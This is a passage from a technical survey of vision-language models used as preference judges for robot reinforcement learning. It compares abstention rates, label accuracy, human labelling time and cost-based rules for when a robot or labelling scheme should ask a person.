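|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,640 | 960 |
| Abstention rate | 55.5% | 29.6% |
| Abstentions | 911 | 284 |
| Usable answers | 729 | 676 |
| Time | 13.6 hours | 9.1 hours |

Both methods needed about 700 usable answers. SPEAR saved 680 queries, 627 of them abstentions, so the saving came almost entirely from asking questions that the VLM would answer. The answers were only slightly more useful. The hours seem to cover only querying the VLM and training the predictor, since those two alone add up to the totals.

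If a person had resolved every abstention, SPEAR would have needed 284 human labels and RL-VLM-F 911. At 200 comparisons an hour, the labeling would have taken about 1.4 hours for SPEAR and 4.6 for RL-VLM-F. These are upper estimates, because both runs would probably have reached 30% success sooner with the extra labels. They also cover only one task and a low success rate, although RL-VLM-F averaged only 34% on this task at the end of training in the main experiments.

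SPEAR therefore reduces the human's work by avoiding hard questions, whereas deferral passes them to the human. The two aims can conflict. Near the end of training, the pairs that the VLM can't compare may be the ones that distinguish an almost closed drawer from a closed one, and SPEAR's score steers the program away from them even though a person may still be able to see the difference.

### Testing the selection rule with a simulated judge

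Wu and colleagues tested the parts of the score separately by training robots to open a drawer under four selection rules. They used a simulated judge because running the VLM for all of these tests would have been expensive.

| How the program picks pairs | Success halfway through training | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.1% | 14.0% |
| Entropy alone | 3.3% | 21.0% |
| Chance of an answer alone | 21.9% | 69.7% |
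| Both combined | 58.4% | 80.7% |

Avoiding unanswerable pairs made far more difference than seeking uncertain ones. At the end of training, the combined rule led the rule based only on the chance of an answer by 11 points, less than the standard deviations between runs (13 and 24 points). Halfway through, it led by 36 points, so the information gain seems mainly to speed up learning.

The simulated judge probably makes the rule look better than it would with a real VLM. Wu and colleagues fitted the judge to the frame-gap results, so it abstains less and makes fewer mistakes as the true difference between two images grows. A rule that chooses pairs the judge is likely to answer therefore also chooses pairs it is likely to get right. A real VLM can be confidently wrong about two very different images, for example when the gripper hides the drawer handle, but the simulated judge almost never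 makes that kind of mistake.

In the main experiments, which used the real VLM, SPEAR averaged an 88.9% success rate over six tasks, compared with 65.1% for RL-VLM-F. That gap doesn't measure the selection rule alone, because SPEAR also helps the robot explore. The VLM writes a rough reward function that guides the robot early in training, and the robot sometimes switches to random actions later. In a separate test with the simulated judge, removing both aids lowered the final success rate from 88.3% to 24.8%.

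The results for PEBBLE also suggest that correct labels alone are not enough. Its scripted teacher answered every question correctly, but the robot opened the drawer in 10.0% of trials, compared with 86.4% for SPEAR. PEBBLE lacked SPEAR's selection rule and exploration aids, and the comparison budget was small for this method. A run of a million steps allows 4,000 comparisons, whereas PEBBLE received 15,000 to 25,000 on a similar task in the ROVED experiments.

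### Real-robot runs

Wu and colleagues also trained one arm of a real two-armed robot, Mobile ALOHA, without any practice in simulation. After every ten attempts, a smaller VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, received 20 pairs of images to compare, taken by a fixed camera at the robot's side.

| Task | Robot steps | Comparisons | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 18,200 | 720 | 364 |
| Opening a window | 16,600 | 660 | 332 |
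| Pushing a ball | 12,600 | 500 | 252 |

(The number of attempts is calculated from the 50 steps in each.) Wu and colleagues report that the robot learned all three tasks, but they give no success rates and don't say how often the VLM abstained or was wrong.

The VLM did all the labelling, but someone still had to put the drawer, window or ball back by hand between attempts, nearly 950 times in total. Each attempt lasted about 55 seconds, including the pause before the next one, so the three tasks took more than 14 hours of robot time, not counting the resets.

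If a robot needs resetting by hand, the person who resets it could also do much of the labelling. Ten attempts take about nine minutes, and labelling 20 comparisons takes about six minutes at 200 an hour. If the VLM abstained on 30% of the pairs, as it did for the drawer in simulation, the person would label only six pairs per round, which would take about two minutes. Deferring every abstention might therefore add little to the time the person already spends with the robot.

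## DAPPER: GPT-5 and humans comparing robot gaits

SPEAR predicts which pairs a judge can compare and sends those to the judge. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar prediction to change how a four-legged robot walks. The robot earns extra reward for gaits that a judge can tell apart from its earlier ones.

Kadokawa and colleagues also tested how well people and GPT-5 compare gaits. With pairs from an ordinary training loop, GPT-5 left 46.9% undecided and got only 61.9% of its labels right. With DAPPER's pairs, it left 23.6% undecided and got 84.7% of its labels right. In a separate test, people couldn't decide on about 60% of the closest pairs. DAPPER isn't a hybrid scheme, because the researchers didn't send GPT-5's undecided pairs to people, but its measurements help estimate how much human work deferral would require.

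### Training gaits that a judge can tell apart

In the usual loop, each version of the policy continues from the last one, so the robot's gaits stay similar and are hard to compare. DAPPER trains a new policy from scratch in every round and keeps the old ones. The judge then compares ten pairs of walks, each with one walk by the new policy and one by an older policy. For each pair, the judge picks the better walk or answers that it can't decide.

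The reward model trains on the decided pairs. A second network trains on all the pairs and predicts the probability D that the judge can decide. The next policy then trains on a mixture of the two:

$$r = 0.4\,R^H + 0.6\,R^D$$

R^H is the reward model's score, and R^D is the average of D over comparisons with the older policies. Suppose both run from 0 to 1. A gait that is easy to tell apart from the older ones (R^H = 0.5, R^D = 0.9) gets a combined score of 0.74, while a better gait that resembles them (R^H = 0.8, R^D = 0.3) gets only 0.50.

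D also influences which older policy appears in a question. The program picks each one with probability proportional to exp(αD), where α is 0.001. Because D lies between 0 and 1, these weights range only from 1 to 1.001, so the choice is nearly uniform. If the published α is right, nearly all of D's benefit comes from the training reward. Removing R^D from that reward more than tripled the number of questions needed when the judge could detect only large differences.

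Most of the experiments used a scripted teacher that answered "can't decide" when two gaits were too close to rank. DAPPER needed about a tenth as many questions as earlier methods, including PEBBLE and SURF, but it still needed hundreds.

### How close two gaits can be before people fail

To set the scripted teacher's limits, Kadokawa and colleagues had five people answer the same 105 questions. Each question showed a video of the target gait, with the robot's body level and 45 cm off the ground, above videos of two other gaits. The person chose the one closer to the target, judging only height and tilt, or clicked "Can't decide". The gaits combined five heights, from 29 to 61 cm, with five tilts, from −8 to 8 degrees.

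With the published ranges filled in, a gait's error is

$$d = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(\frac{|\text{height} - 45|}{40} + \frac{|\text{tilt}|}{20}\right)$$

The gap between two gaits' errors measures how easy the gaits are to tell apart. A level robot that is 8 cm too low has an error of 0.14. One that is 16 cm too low and tilted by 4 degrees has an error of 0.42, so the gap is 0.28.

When the gap was small, people left about 60% of pairs undecided. Everyone could decide on every pair only when the gap was above 0.4, which is about as large as the gap between the target gait and the robot that is 16 cm too low and tilted. When people did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every gap, and always right above 0.3.

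In some of the undecided pairs, neither gait is better. A robot at 37 cm and one at 53 cm look very different, but both miss the target by 8 cm. The 25 gaits make 300 possible pairs, and 68 of these are exact ties if the robots walked at the intended heights and tilts. "Can't decide" is the correct answer for these ties. A predictor based mainly on image similarity, such as SPEAR's, could easily misclassify a tie between different-looking gaits as simple to judge.

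Some of the answers counted as wrong may also be differences of opinion. The formula treats 8 cm of height as equal to 4 degrees of tilt, but the participants could give more weight to either.

### Forcing GPT-5 to say "can't decide"

Kadokawa and colleagues write, without giving a rate, that VLMs rarely choose "Can't decide" when they have the option. Their prompt therefore required GPT-5 to use a statistical test. The model received three frames from each of three videos, one of the target gait and two of the gaits to compare. It had to estimate the robot's height and tilt in every frame and then apply Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. If neither height nor tilt differed significantly (p < 0.1), GPT-5 had to answer "Can't decide".

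With three frames per video and a similar spread in both, the two averages must differ by about 1.7 times the standard deviation between frames to pass the test. If GPT-5's height estimates have a standard deviation of 3 cm, for example, the average heights must differ by about 5 cm. Like agreement over repeated answers, the test measures how steady the estimates are and misses consistent errors. If GPT-5 misjudges a robot's height in the same way in all three frames, the wrong answer passes.

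The test can also let through pairs with no real difference. Each feature has about a 10% chance of looking significant by accident, so the chance that at least one of the two does is about 19% if they are independent. GPT-5 had to do the statistics itself, and Kadokawa and colleagues don't report whether it did them correctly.

Each method ran five times with up to 1,000 questions per run. The undecided rates and accuracies varied a lot, with standard deviations of 13 to 16 percentage points. The effect on the robot was much clearer. With DAPPER, the final gait had an average error of 0.005, well below the target of 0.02, compared with 0.318 for the ordinary loop. DAPPER produced pairs that were easier to judge, without making GPT-5 a better judge of any particular pair.

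### Overconfident but often undecided

GPT-5 answered "Can't decide" on 46.9% of the pairs from the ordinary loop because a rule in the prompt required that answer when its estimates failed a statistical test. The figure doesn't measure how often GPT-5 would have expressed doubt without the test, so it is consistent with the claim by Kadokawa and colleagues that GPT-5 is overconfident and avoids "Can't decide".

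A model can also abstain often and still be overconfident about the rest. On the pairs that passed the test, GPT-5 was wrong 38% of the time, not much better than chance. Deferring only the undecided pairs to humans would leave all of those errors in place.

We can roughly estimate how well GPT-5's abstentions pick out its mistakes by assuming it would have been right half the time on the pairs it left undecided. In the ordinary loop, deferring those 47% of pairs would catch 54% of its mistakes, an AUROC of about 0.56. With DAPPER's pairs, deferring 24% would catch half of the mistakes, an AUROC of about 0.67. The signal is almost useless when most pairs are close, as with SPEAR's closest frames, and moderately useful when more pairs are easy. We can't test a finer signal because Kadokawa and colleagues didn't ask GPT-5 for a confidence percentage.

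GPT-5 also rarely abstains when it compares texts. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), it could answer A, B or tie, and it chose a tie on only 3.9% of pairs. A separate analysis covered 3,662 pairs in which one answer was better but GPT-5 had given both the same score when rating each alone. When it compared them directly, it picked a side 97.9% of the time and was right on 78.5%. In that test, abstaining more often would mostly have discarded correct answers.

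Other models abstain too readily. *GenArena* (2026) tested a VLM as a judge of generated images. When the prompt allowed ties, the model declared one in nearly 40% of cases where people saw a clear winner. On pairs with a winner, its accuracy was 54.9% when ties were allowed and 83.9% when it had to choose. The abstention rate depends heavily on the model and the prompt, so anyone building a hybrid scheme that defers abstentions to humans would need to measure it before estimating how much human work is left.

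### Pairs that are hard for the model and for people

People can do about as badly as GPT-5 on close pairs. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had people compare clips of a simulated two-legged walker. Some were the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most. For others, the program first favoured pairs that people's earlier answers suggested they could tell apart. The table shows the outcome per 100 pairs, calculated from the published percentages.

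| Judge and pairs | Undecided | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ordinary loop | 47 | 33 | 20 | 62% |
| People, pairs chosen by disagreement | 47 | 36 | 18 | 67% |
| GPT-5, DAPPER | 24 | 65 | 12 | 85% |
| People, CLARIFY | 37 | 55 | 8 | 87% |

GPT-5 and people match in the top two rows partly by coincidence, because the robots and the pairs were different. But the match shows that people are imperfect judges to fall back on. CLARIFY's pairs also led to better walking, with an average return of 421 compared with 266, from 100 human answers per run.

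Choosing pairs on which reward models disagree tends to select segments with nearly equal rewards. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) explains why with a simple model in which several reward models estimate each segment's total reward with random errors of the same size. If the true totals are far apart, the predicted preference stays near 0% or 100% despite these errors. If the totals are nearly equal, the same errors can push it well to either side of 50%, so disagreement is highest. The researchers also labelled pairs of 1.5-second clips themselves, 60 pairs at each difference in reward, and made more mistakes as the difference shrank.

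People will therefore leave some of the deferred pairs undecided too. Suppose GPT-5 leaves 469 of 1,000 pairs undecided and a scheme sends those to people. If people do as they did on DAPPER's closest gaits, they will leave about 281 undecided and label 188, at least 150 of them correctly. Deferral will not correct the 202 wrong labels that GPT-5 gave to the other pairs.

Forcing people to choose would produce more labels but probably also more errors. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), simulated users consistently gave fewer wrong answers when they could say "About Equal". Better questions can also make choosing easier. In user studies by Bıyık and colleagues, with 15 people in simulation and 12 with a real robot, participants rated questions chosen by information gain as easier than those chosen by volume removal, which included pairs they couldn't tell apart.

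People also contradict themselves. In a test of *FARPLS* (2024), a labeling tool for robot videos, 42 people each compared 115 pairs of videos in which a robot arm successfully moved a can. Ten of the pairs were repeats. With a plain interface, people gave the same answer to a repeated pair 79% of the time. If errors are random and there are two possible answers, that implies an error rate of about 12% per answer. In interviews before the main test, some participants described the work as boring and exhausting, and one didn't notice the can lightly hitting the table. With aids such as buttons that jump to key moments, consistency rose to 89%, but labeling took 39% longer.

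### How long the answers take

Each answer in the DAPPER test took about 7 seconds on average. At that rate, 1,000 labels take about 2 hours. Using a version of LIV adapted to an earlier task, ROVED saved 22,500 labels on opening a drawer, which would take about 44 hours to provide.

The 7 seconds come from comparing the height and tilt of a walking robot, which is a different task from judging a robot arm. Other studies suggest that comparison times vary widely. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), paid contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to compare a pair of clips, each one to two seconds long. The FARPLS videos lasted up to 8 seconds and took longer to compare.

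| Study | Seconds per comparison | Hours for 1,000 | Hours for 22,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* | 3–5 | 0.8–1.4 | 19–31 |
| DAPPER | 7 | 1.9 | 44 |
| FARPLS, plain interface | 11.7 | 3.3 | 73 |
| FARPLS, with aids | 16.3 | 4.5 | 102 |

People probably take longer than average to compare close pairs. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) cites psychological research showing that people answer more slowly when their preference is weak. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes evidence that response times reflect how far apart two options are in value. Kadokawa and colleagues deliberately included both easy and hard pairs and report only the overall average, so each comparison should take more than 7 seconds if a scheme defers mostly close pairs.

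Undecided answers further increase the time needed for each correct label. The 469 deferred pairs in the example would take 55 minutes at 7 seconds each and yield about 150 correct labels, or one every 22 seconds.

ROVED could also save more than 44 hours. If the close pairs that PEBBLE tends to select take people 14 seconds each, it would save 88 hours.

These figures cover only the time spent answering. In the human test in *RIME*, each student spent about 5 minutes labeling, but the session took about 20 minutes because the students had to wait for the robot to train. The wait would be much longer with DAPPER, where each round has 12 to 13 minutes of training and only about 70 seconds of questions. A person who answered 1,000 questions in batches of ten would do 2 hours of labeling spread over about 22 hours.

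## Failure diagnosis: six models' confidence and the cost of asking a human

Without a fixed label budget, a hybrid scheme must determine whether another question is worth a person's time. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) makes this calculation for a simulated robot that has just failed at a task and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. At the default costs, the robot should ask when its diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. None of the six vision-language models tested adjusted its questions to the cost of asking, and their stated confidence didn't help identify wrong diagnoses.

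In failure diagnosis, the model sees one failed attempt and picks the cause from a short list, whereas in comparison labelling it sees two segments and picks the better one. The rule for when to ask a human and the ways of measuring confidence carry over to comparisons with small changes. The accuracy figures don't, because naming a hidden cause takes different skills from judging which of two drawers is more open.

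### Failures with known causes

The cause of a real failure is often uncertain, so there is nothing to check a diagnosis against. Pathak and Krishna therefore caused the failures themselves. A scripted program made a simulated arm pick up an object and carry it to a goal, while the simulator changed one condition. Without such changes, the program succeeded at least 95% of the time. They kept 2,200 failed attempts for each of three kinds of failure.

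| Kind of failure | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Grasp: the object slips out during the lift | Weak grip (20–80% of normal force), heavy object (1.5 to 4 times normal), or slippery surface |
| Detection: the robot can't find the object | Another object hides 40–95% of it, it is absent, the instruction uses a name the robot doesn't know, or the light is dim |
| Placement: the robot can't put the object down | The container is closed, at least 70% full, or out of reach |

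### What images and force data reveal

A model may misdiagnose a failure because the model is poor or because its input doesn't contain enough information to identify the cause. To tell these apart, Pathak and Krishna trained small classifiers to predict the cause from either the camera images or the robot's force data (wrist forces and gripper measurements). If a small classifier can predict the cause, the data must contain that information.

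A score was accepted only after three checks. Accuracy had to fall to chance when the labels were scrambled, and it had to hold up with camera angles and scene appearances absent from training. The training and test attempts also had to come from separate simulation runs.

| Failure | Input | Accuracy | Accuracy of always naming the most common cause | Accuracy from new camera angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
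| Detection | Images | 0.910 | 0.315 | 0.813 |
| Grasp | Images | 0.545 | 0.347 | 0.506 |
| Grasp | Force data | 0.986 | 0.347 | – |
| Placement | Images | 0.998 | 0.397 | 0.605 |

The placement score failed the camera check. One cause of placement failure is a moved container, so the classifier had learned where the container usually sits in the image. Pathak and Krishna therefore dropped placement failures from the rest of the study.

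Detection failures are visible before the robot moves, and could be identified from a single image taken before the attempt with an accuracy of 0.912. For grasp failures, the best of five increasingly powerful image classifiers reached an accuracy of 0.545, though a stronger one might do better.

The contrast between the two kinds of failure comes partly from the simulator, as Pathak and Krishna acknowledge. It doesn't draw grip force, weight or friction, whereas a real camera might show the arm sagging under a heavy object. But contact is often not visible in real video either. Navasardyan and colleagues found that models performed close to chance when judging assembly tasks. Four of their 14 data sources include force or sound recordings, but the models in that test received only images and the instruction.

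Researchers could run a similar check for comparisons by training a small classifier in a simulator to predict the scripted teacher's labels from the camera images. High accuracy on new camera angles would show that the images contain enough information to predict the labels, so a VLM's mistakes would come from the model rather than the images.

### Diagnoses from images alone

The six models have between 7 and 16 billion parameters and public weights: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Cosmos-Reason2-8B, Cosmos3-Nano, InternVL3-8B, Pixtral-12B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. Each model received eight images from a failed attempt, the robot's instruction and a list of causes that ended with "cannot be determined". Choosing that option counts as a refusal. In another round, the researchers removed it so the models had to name a cause. The test set had 35 grasp failures and 36 detection failures.

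Three models refused almost every time, and the other three almost always named a cause. On grasp failures, the best score was 0.343, while always naming the most common cause would have been right 40% of the time. On detection failures, the best score was 0.194 when refusal was allowed, compared with 0.306 for always naming the most common cause.

Pathak and Krishna write that accuracy from images never beat this simple strategy, but their results include two exceptions. When the models had to name a cause for detection failures, Pixtral scored 0.417 and Cosmos3-Nano 0.389. Pixtral got only four more attempts right than the simple strategy, and Cosmos3-Nano only three. Both scored far below the classifier's 0.910.

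Five of the six models got 11 of the 35 grasp failures right when they had to answer. This would happen if each of them named the same cause for every failure and that cause was correct for 11 of them.

The models' errors seem to have come more from perception than from reasoning. When the prompt stated the key fact about a detection failure in a sentence, Pixtral picked the right cause 90% of the time and Cosmos3-Nano 100%. When they had to describe the cause from the images in their own words, they were right 8% and 0% of the time. Neither model's answers ever mentioned the lighting in the dim scenes, and Cosmos3-Nano described a largely hidden object as visible. Adding three worked examples to the prompt didn't help any of the models.

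### Moving the refusal option

Refusals depended heavily on the prompt's layout. Pathak and Krishna tried three wordings of the refusal option with three of the models, placing it first or last in the list.

| Model | Failure | Refusals, option last | Refusals, option first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Grasp | 100% | 3–6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Detection | 78% | 0% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Detection | 89–97% | 3–25% |
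| Cosmos3-Nano | Detection | 97–100% | 61–92% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Grasp | 100% | 100% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | Grasp | 100% | 97–100% |

When the refusal option was listed first, Qwen chose whichever option was second on 33 of the 35 grasp failures. Its token probabilities strongly favored refusing when the refusal option was last, and were about as strongly against refusing when it was first. A program that used these probabilities as confidence would have rated Qwen as confident in both cases.

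The two Cosmos models kept refusing on grasp failures, which is reasonable because the images show little about the cause. But Cosmos3-Nano also refused on most detection failures, where the images do show the cause, so we can infer little from its refusals about whether the evidence is there.

This could be expensive for a hybrid scheme that defers abstentions to humans. If a VLM behaved like Qwen on grasp failures, moving one line of the prompt would change the number of questions sent to humans from all 1,000 to between 30 and 60. Testing a few hundred pairs with the abstention option in both positions would reveal the problem before anyone hired labellers.

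Newer text models are less sensitive to the order of the answer options. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave logic questions to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Moving the "Unknown" option changed the abstention rate by at most 4.1 percentage points. Offering the option at all had a much larger effect. On true-or-false questions that all had a definite answer, the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points. Adding a meaningless option, such as "Cerulean", had a similar effect.

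When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right, well above the 50% expected from guessing but below their usual accuracy of about 79%. The models had therefore abstained on harder questions, but also on many they could answer. On questions with four possible answers, adding "Unknown" made little difference. A comparison of two segments has the same form as a true-or-false question, so some of the abstentions that a hybrid scheme sends to people may come from the answer format.

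Other models abstain too rarely. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) paired robot images with 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out as given, such as a request for an object that isn't there. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 39.0% of them, the most of any model, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on 16.5%. When several objects fitted the description, the models almost always picked one without asking, abstaining only 2.6% of the time. More reasoning effort made GPT-5.4 abstain less often.

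On a sample of 1,000 instructions, a prompt that explicitly allowed abstention raised the abstention rate from 18.2% to 90.8% for the Gemini robotics model and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But abstaining was the correct response to every instruction in the test, so a model that always abstained would have scored 100%. The test therefore doesn't measure how many good instructions the prompt would make a model turn down.

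### Three measures of confidence

Pathak and Krishna recorded each model's stated confidence, its token probability and how well its answers agreed over five repeats. They examined Qwen and Cosmos-Reason2 in the most detail. On grasp failures, Qwen's stated confidence was always 50 and Cosmos-Reason2's was always 100, even when its answer was "cannot be determined". Confidence that never changes can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. When the models had to name a cause, their stated confidence took a few different values, but these were unrelated to whether the answer was right.

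Few diagnoses from images were better than guesses, so they were a poor test of confidence. The researchers therefore gave the models the force data as ten lines of text, including the peak force and when the object began to slip. The table shows how accurately the models diagnosed grasp failures from this text when they had to name a cause.

| Model | Images | Force data as text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
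| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.314 | 0.286 | 0.514 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 0.314 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 0.314 | 0.457 | 0.486 |
| InternVL3 | 0.314 | 0.514 | 0.457 |
| Pixtral | 0.343 | 0.486 | 0.457 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.314 | 0.543 | 0.314 |

Four models beat the 0.400 baseline with the text alone, though only by two to five attempts out of 35. Qwen beat it only when it had both the text and the images. Adding images removed Llama's entire gain. *ProTracer* (2026) takes an approach similar to the force-data text, using a program to turn the robot's own sensor readings into sentences that existing VLMs can analyse together with the video.

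About half the answers were right, which made this a fairer test of the confidence signals, and most of them failed. Pathak and Krishna measured the rank correlation ρ between confidence and correctness, which is positive if right answers tend to have higher confidence. It was −0.44 for Pixtral's stated confidence and −0.55 for the agreement between Llama's repeated answers. Both signals tended to be higher on wrong answers, so deferring the least confident answers would have sent people mostly correct ones.

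Only Pixtral's token probability was useful for predicting whether an answer was correct (ρ = +0.50). At an accuracy of about one half, this corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.79, within the range that Yona and colleagues found typical for factual questions. Pixtral's stated confidence tended to be higher when its answers were wrong, so the choice of measure mattered more here than the choice of model. InternVL3's token probabilities were all within 0.0001 of 1, too close together to be useful.

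These correlations come from very few attempts. If Pixtral's is based on the 35 test failures, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. With six models and three measures, one or two large correlations could also arise by chance.

Token probability can also fail when images are very dark. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* tested Qwen2-VL-2B on food photographs. The model's accuracy dropped from 99% on clean images to 22% on the darkest ones, where the AUROC of its token probability was only 0.62 and its stated confidence still averaged 87%. A robot working in poor light would need a separate check of image quality.

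### When a question is worth its price

Pathak and Krishna express all costs in units of one repair attempt. A correct repair costs 1. A wrong repair costs 10 more, because the robot has to undo it and start again. A question costs 3, for the interruption to the person. Let p be the probability that the model's diagnosis is right. The expected cost of acting on it is

$$\text{act} = p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 11 = 11 - 10p$$

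The person isn't always helpful. The answer names the true cause 80% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time. The other 15% of answers are too vague to use, and the robot then acts on its own diagnosis. The expected cost of asking is

$$\text{ask} = 3 + 0.80 \times 1 + 0.15\,(11 - 10p) + 0.05 \times 11 = 6 - 1.5p$$

Acting and asking cost the same when 8.5p = 5, or p ≈ 0.59, where p is the probability that the diagnosis is right. The robot should ask when p is below this value and act when it is above. At p = 0.4, acting costs 7.0 and asking costs 5.4. At p = 0.8, acting costs 3.0 and asking costs 4.8.

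The threshold depends on the price of a question. For any price C, asking costs C + 3 − 1.5p, and the threshold becomes

$$p^* = \frac{8 - C}{8.5}$$

| Price of a question | Ask if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 8 or more | Never ask |

Calibration matters here in a way it doesn't with a fixed budget. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 80% but it is right only 40% of the time. Because 80% is above the 59% threshold, the program acts at a cost of 7.0, when asking a human would have cost 5.4.

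Pathak and Krishna set p to the model's measured accuracy instead of its confidence. They staged 25 failures of each kind and counted how often each model was right. Each model's p is therefore the same for every failure of a given kind, so the policy asks about all of them or none. For the two main models on grasp failures, p was about 0.32, and the policy asks as long as a question costs less than about 5.3. With only 25 failures, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 17% and 52%, which puts the break-even cost between 3.6 and 6.5. The policy would still ask at a cost of 3 anywhere in that range. Other methods set the threshold to guarantee a limit on errors, as the section on uncertainty-aware policy steering describes.

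A good confidence signal could do better than always or never asking a human. The ideal policy would ask only when the model is wrong. For a model that is right 48.6% of the time, always asking costs 5.3 per failure and the ideal policy costs 3.6, so the possible gain is 1.7. Pixtral's token probability recovered 56% of the possible gain in the study, which would be about 0.95 per failure in this example. The best signal from Cosmos-Reason2 recovered 8%, and those from Qwen, InternVL3 and Llama recovered nothing. Asking whenever repeated runs disagreed also recovered nothing.

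### The same rule for preference labels

The calculation is simpler for comparisons. Suppose a human label costs C, a wrong label does damage worth W, and the human is right with probability h. Keeping the model's label has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, and asking the human costs C + (1 − h)W. Asking is cheaper when

$$p < h - \frac{C}{W}$$

If people are right 95% of the time and a wrong label does as much damage as four human labels cost, the program should ask whenever p is below 0.70. If people get only 85% right on close pairs, the threshold drops to 0.60. A model choosing between two segments should be right at least half the time, so if people are right 95% of the time and a wrong label does less damage than about 2.2 human labels cost, it's never worth asking.

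W is difficult to determine because a wrong preference label causes harm later, through the reward model. W probably also varies from pair to pair. In the pole-balancing test by Li and colleagues, most of the VLM's mistakes involved nearly identical images and did little harm. Mistakes may therefore matter least on the pairs where a model is least likely to be right. Asking a human about those pairs would then be worth less than one would expect from the model's low accuracy.

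### How often the models asked

In the next test, the models chose between naming a cause and asking one question. The prompt stated the costs, and a question cost 1, 3, 6 or 10. The models' accuracies on grasp failures were about 0.32, so they should have asked when a question cost 1 or 3 and named a cause when it cost 6 or 10.

Qwen, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano asked a human every time, whatever the cost of asking. As the cost rose, InternVL3's rate of asking on grasp failures fell from 97% to 77%, a small change in the right direction. Llama asked only 19–29% of the time, even when the cost was low.

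Asking too often and asking too rarely both led to losses. With the cost of asking a human set at 10, Qwen asked constantly and lost between 4.6 and 6.3 units per failure compared with the best fixed policy. With the cost set at 1, Llama asked too rarely and lost up to 5.05 units.

Another version of the prompt told the models to ask exactly when their chance of being right was below the calculated threshold. Cosmos-Reason2 asked on only 11% of grasp failures, although asking was the better choice on all of them when the penalty for asking was 3. The rule was correct, but the model applied it to a confidence that was always 100. Someone designing a hybrid scheme could make the same mistake by applying a sensible threshold to a confidence score they haven't checked.

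Stronger models may respond better to descriptions of the cost of asking a human. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on text-based tasks for users whose time was described as more or less valuable. It completed more of the work when it could question a supervisor (64.9%) than an executive (56%), but gained more from each question to the executive. The prompt for the executive included an explicit instruction to interrupt only when a factual failure would otherwise follow, so the model didn't have to infer this from a price.

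Training can also help models ask better questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that leading coding agents were poor at judging when they needed help. Reinforcement learning that rewarded well-chosen questions improved a 32-billion-parameter model's questions and success rate, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of tasks.

### What one answer was worth

Pathak and Krishna have results for four models, which named the right cause 70–81% of the time after asking a human, up from about a third or less without help. A model that always followed a clear answer and fell back on its own 32% accuracy after a vague one would reach about 85%, so the models didn't use some useful answers.

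A program gave the answers in nearly the same words as the list of causes. To test how much this mattered, Pathak and Krishna rephrased the answers to be less direct. For a hidden object, the original answer said it was "tucked behind the other thing", while an indirect answer might say that only half of the target was visible. With indirect answers, accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for Qwen and from 77% to 48% for Cosmos3-Nano, but changed much less for the other two models. One of the models that did poorly interpreted "it skidded out" to mean that the object was absent.

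The drop in accuracy can reverse the decision about whether to ask a human. The table applies the study's costs, with the cost of a question set to 3, to each model's accuracy before and after rephrasing. The comparison is approximate because the cost of acting is based on each model's combined accuracy on grasp and detection failures.

| Model | Cost of acting | Cost of asking, original wording | Cost of asking, indirect wording |
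|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8.6 | 6.1 | 8.6 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 7.5 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

With indirect answers, Cosmos3-Nano would do better not to ask, and Qwen would gain nothing from asking. The test was harsh because the researchers removed every reply that shared a word with the descriptions of the causes. Real people would use some of those words by chance, and a robot could also show them those descriptions. Preference labels largely avoid the problem, since a person can answer by clicking on the better segment.

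The scripted answers may also be too generous because the program had access to the true cause, whereas a person watching a failed grasp might be unable to tell a heavy object from a slippery one. As with close pairs of segments, the person may lack the same information as the model. Suppose that, on grasp failures, people named the right cause 50% of the time, gave a vague answer 45% of the time and were wrong 5% of the time. The cost of asking would then be 9 − 4.5p, and the threshold would fall from 59% to 36%. At an accuracy of 0.32, asking would barely be worthwhile.

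For grasp failures, the robot's own force data can be a better source than a person. Pathak and Krishna assigned a cost of 0.5 to checking the force data. For four of the six models, this became the lowest-cost choice once asking a person cost 6 or more. Llama wasn't among them because it received the images along with the force data as text, and the images cancelled its gain from the text. With the text alone, its 54% accuracy would have lowered the cost to 6.1, compared with 7.9 for acting on the images. Hybrid labelling schemes could likewise try a lower-cost source, such as the text model in PRIMT, before asking a person.

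### Stronger models

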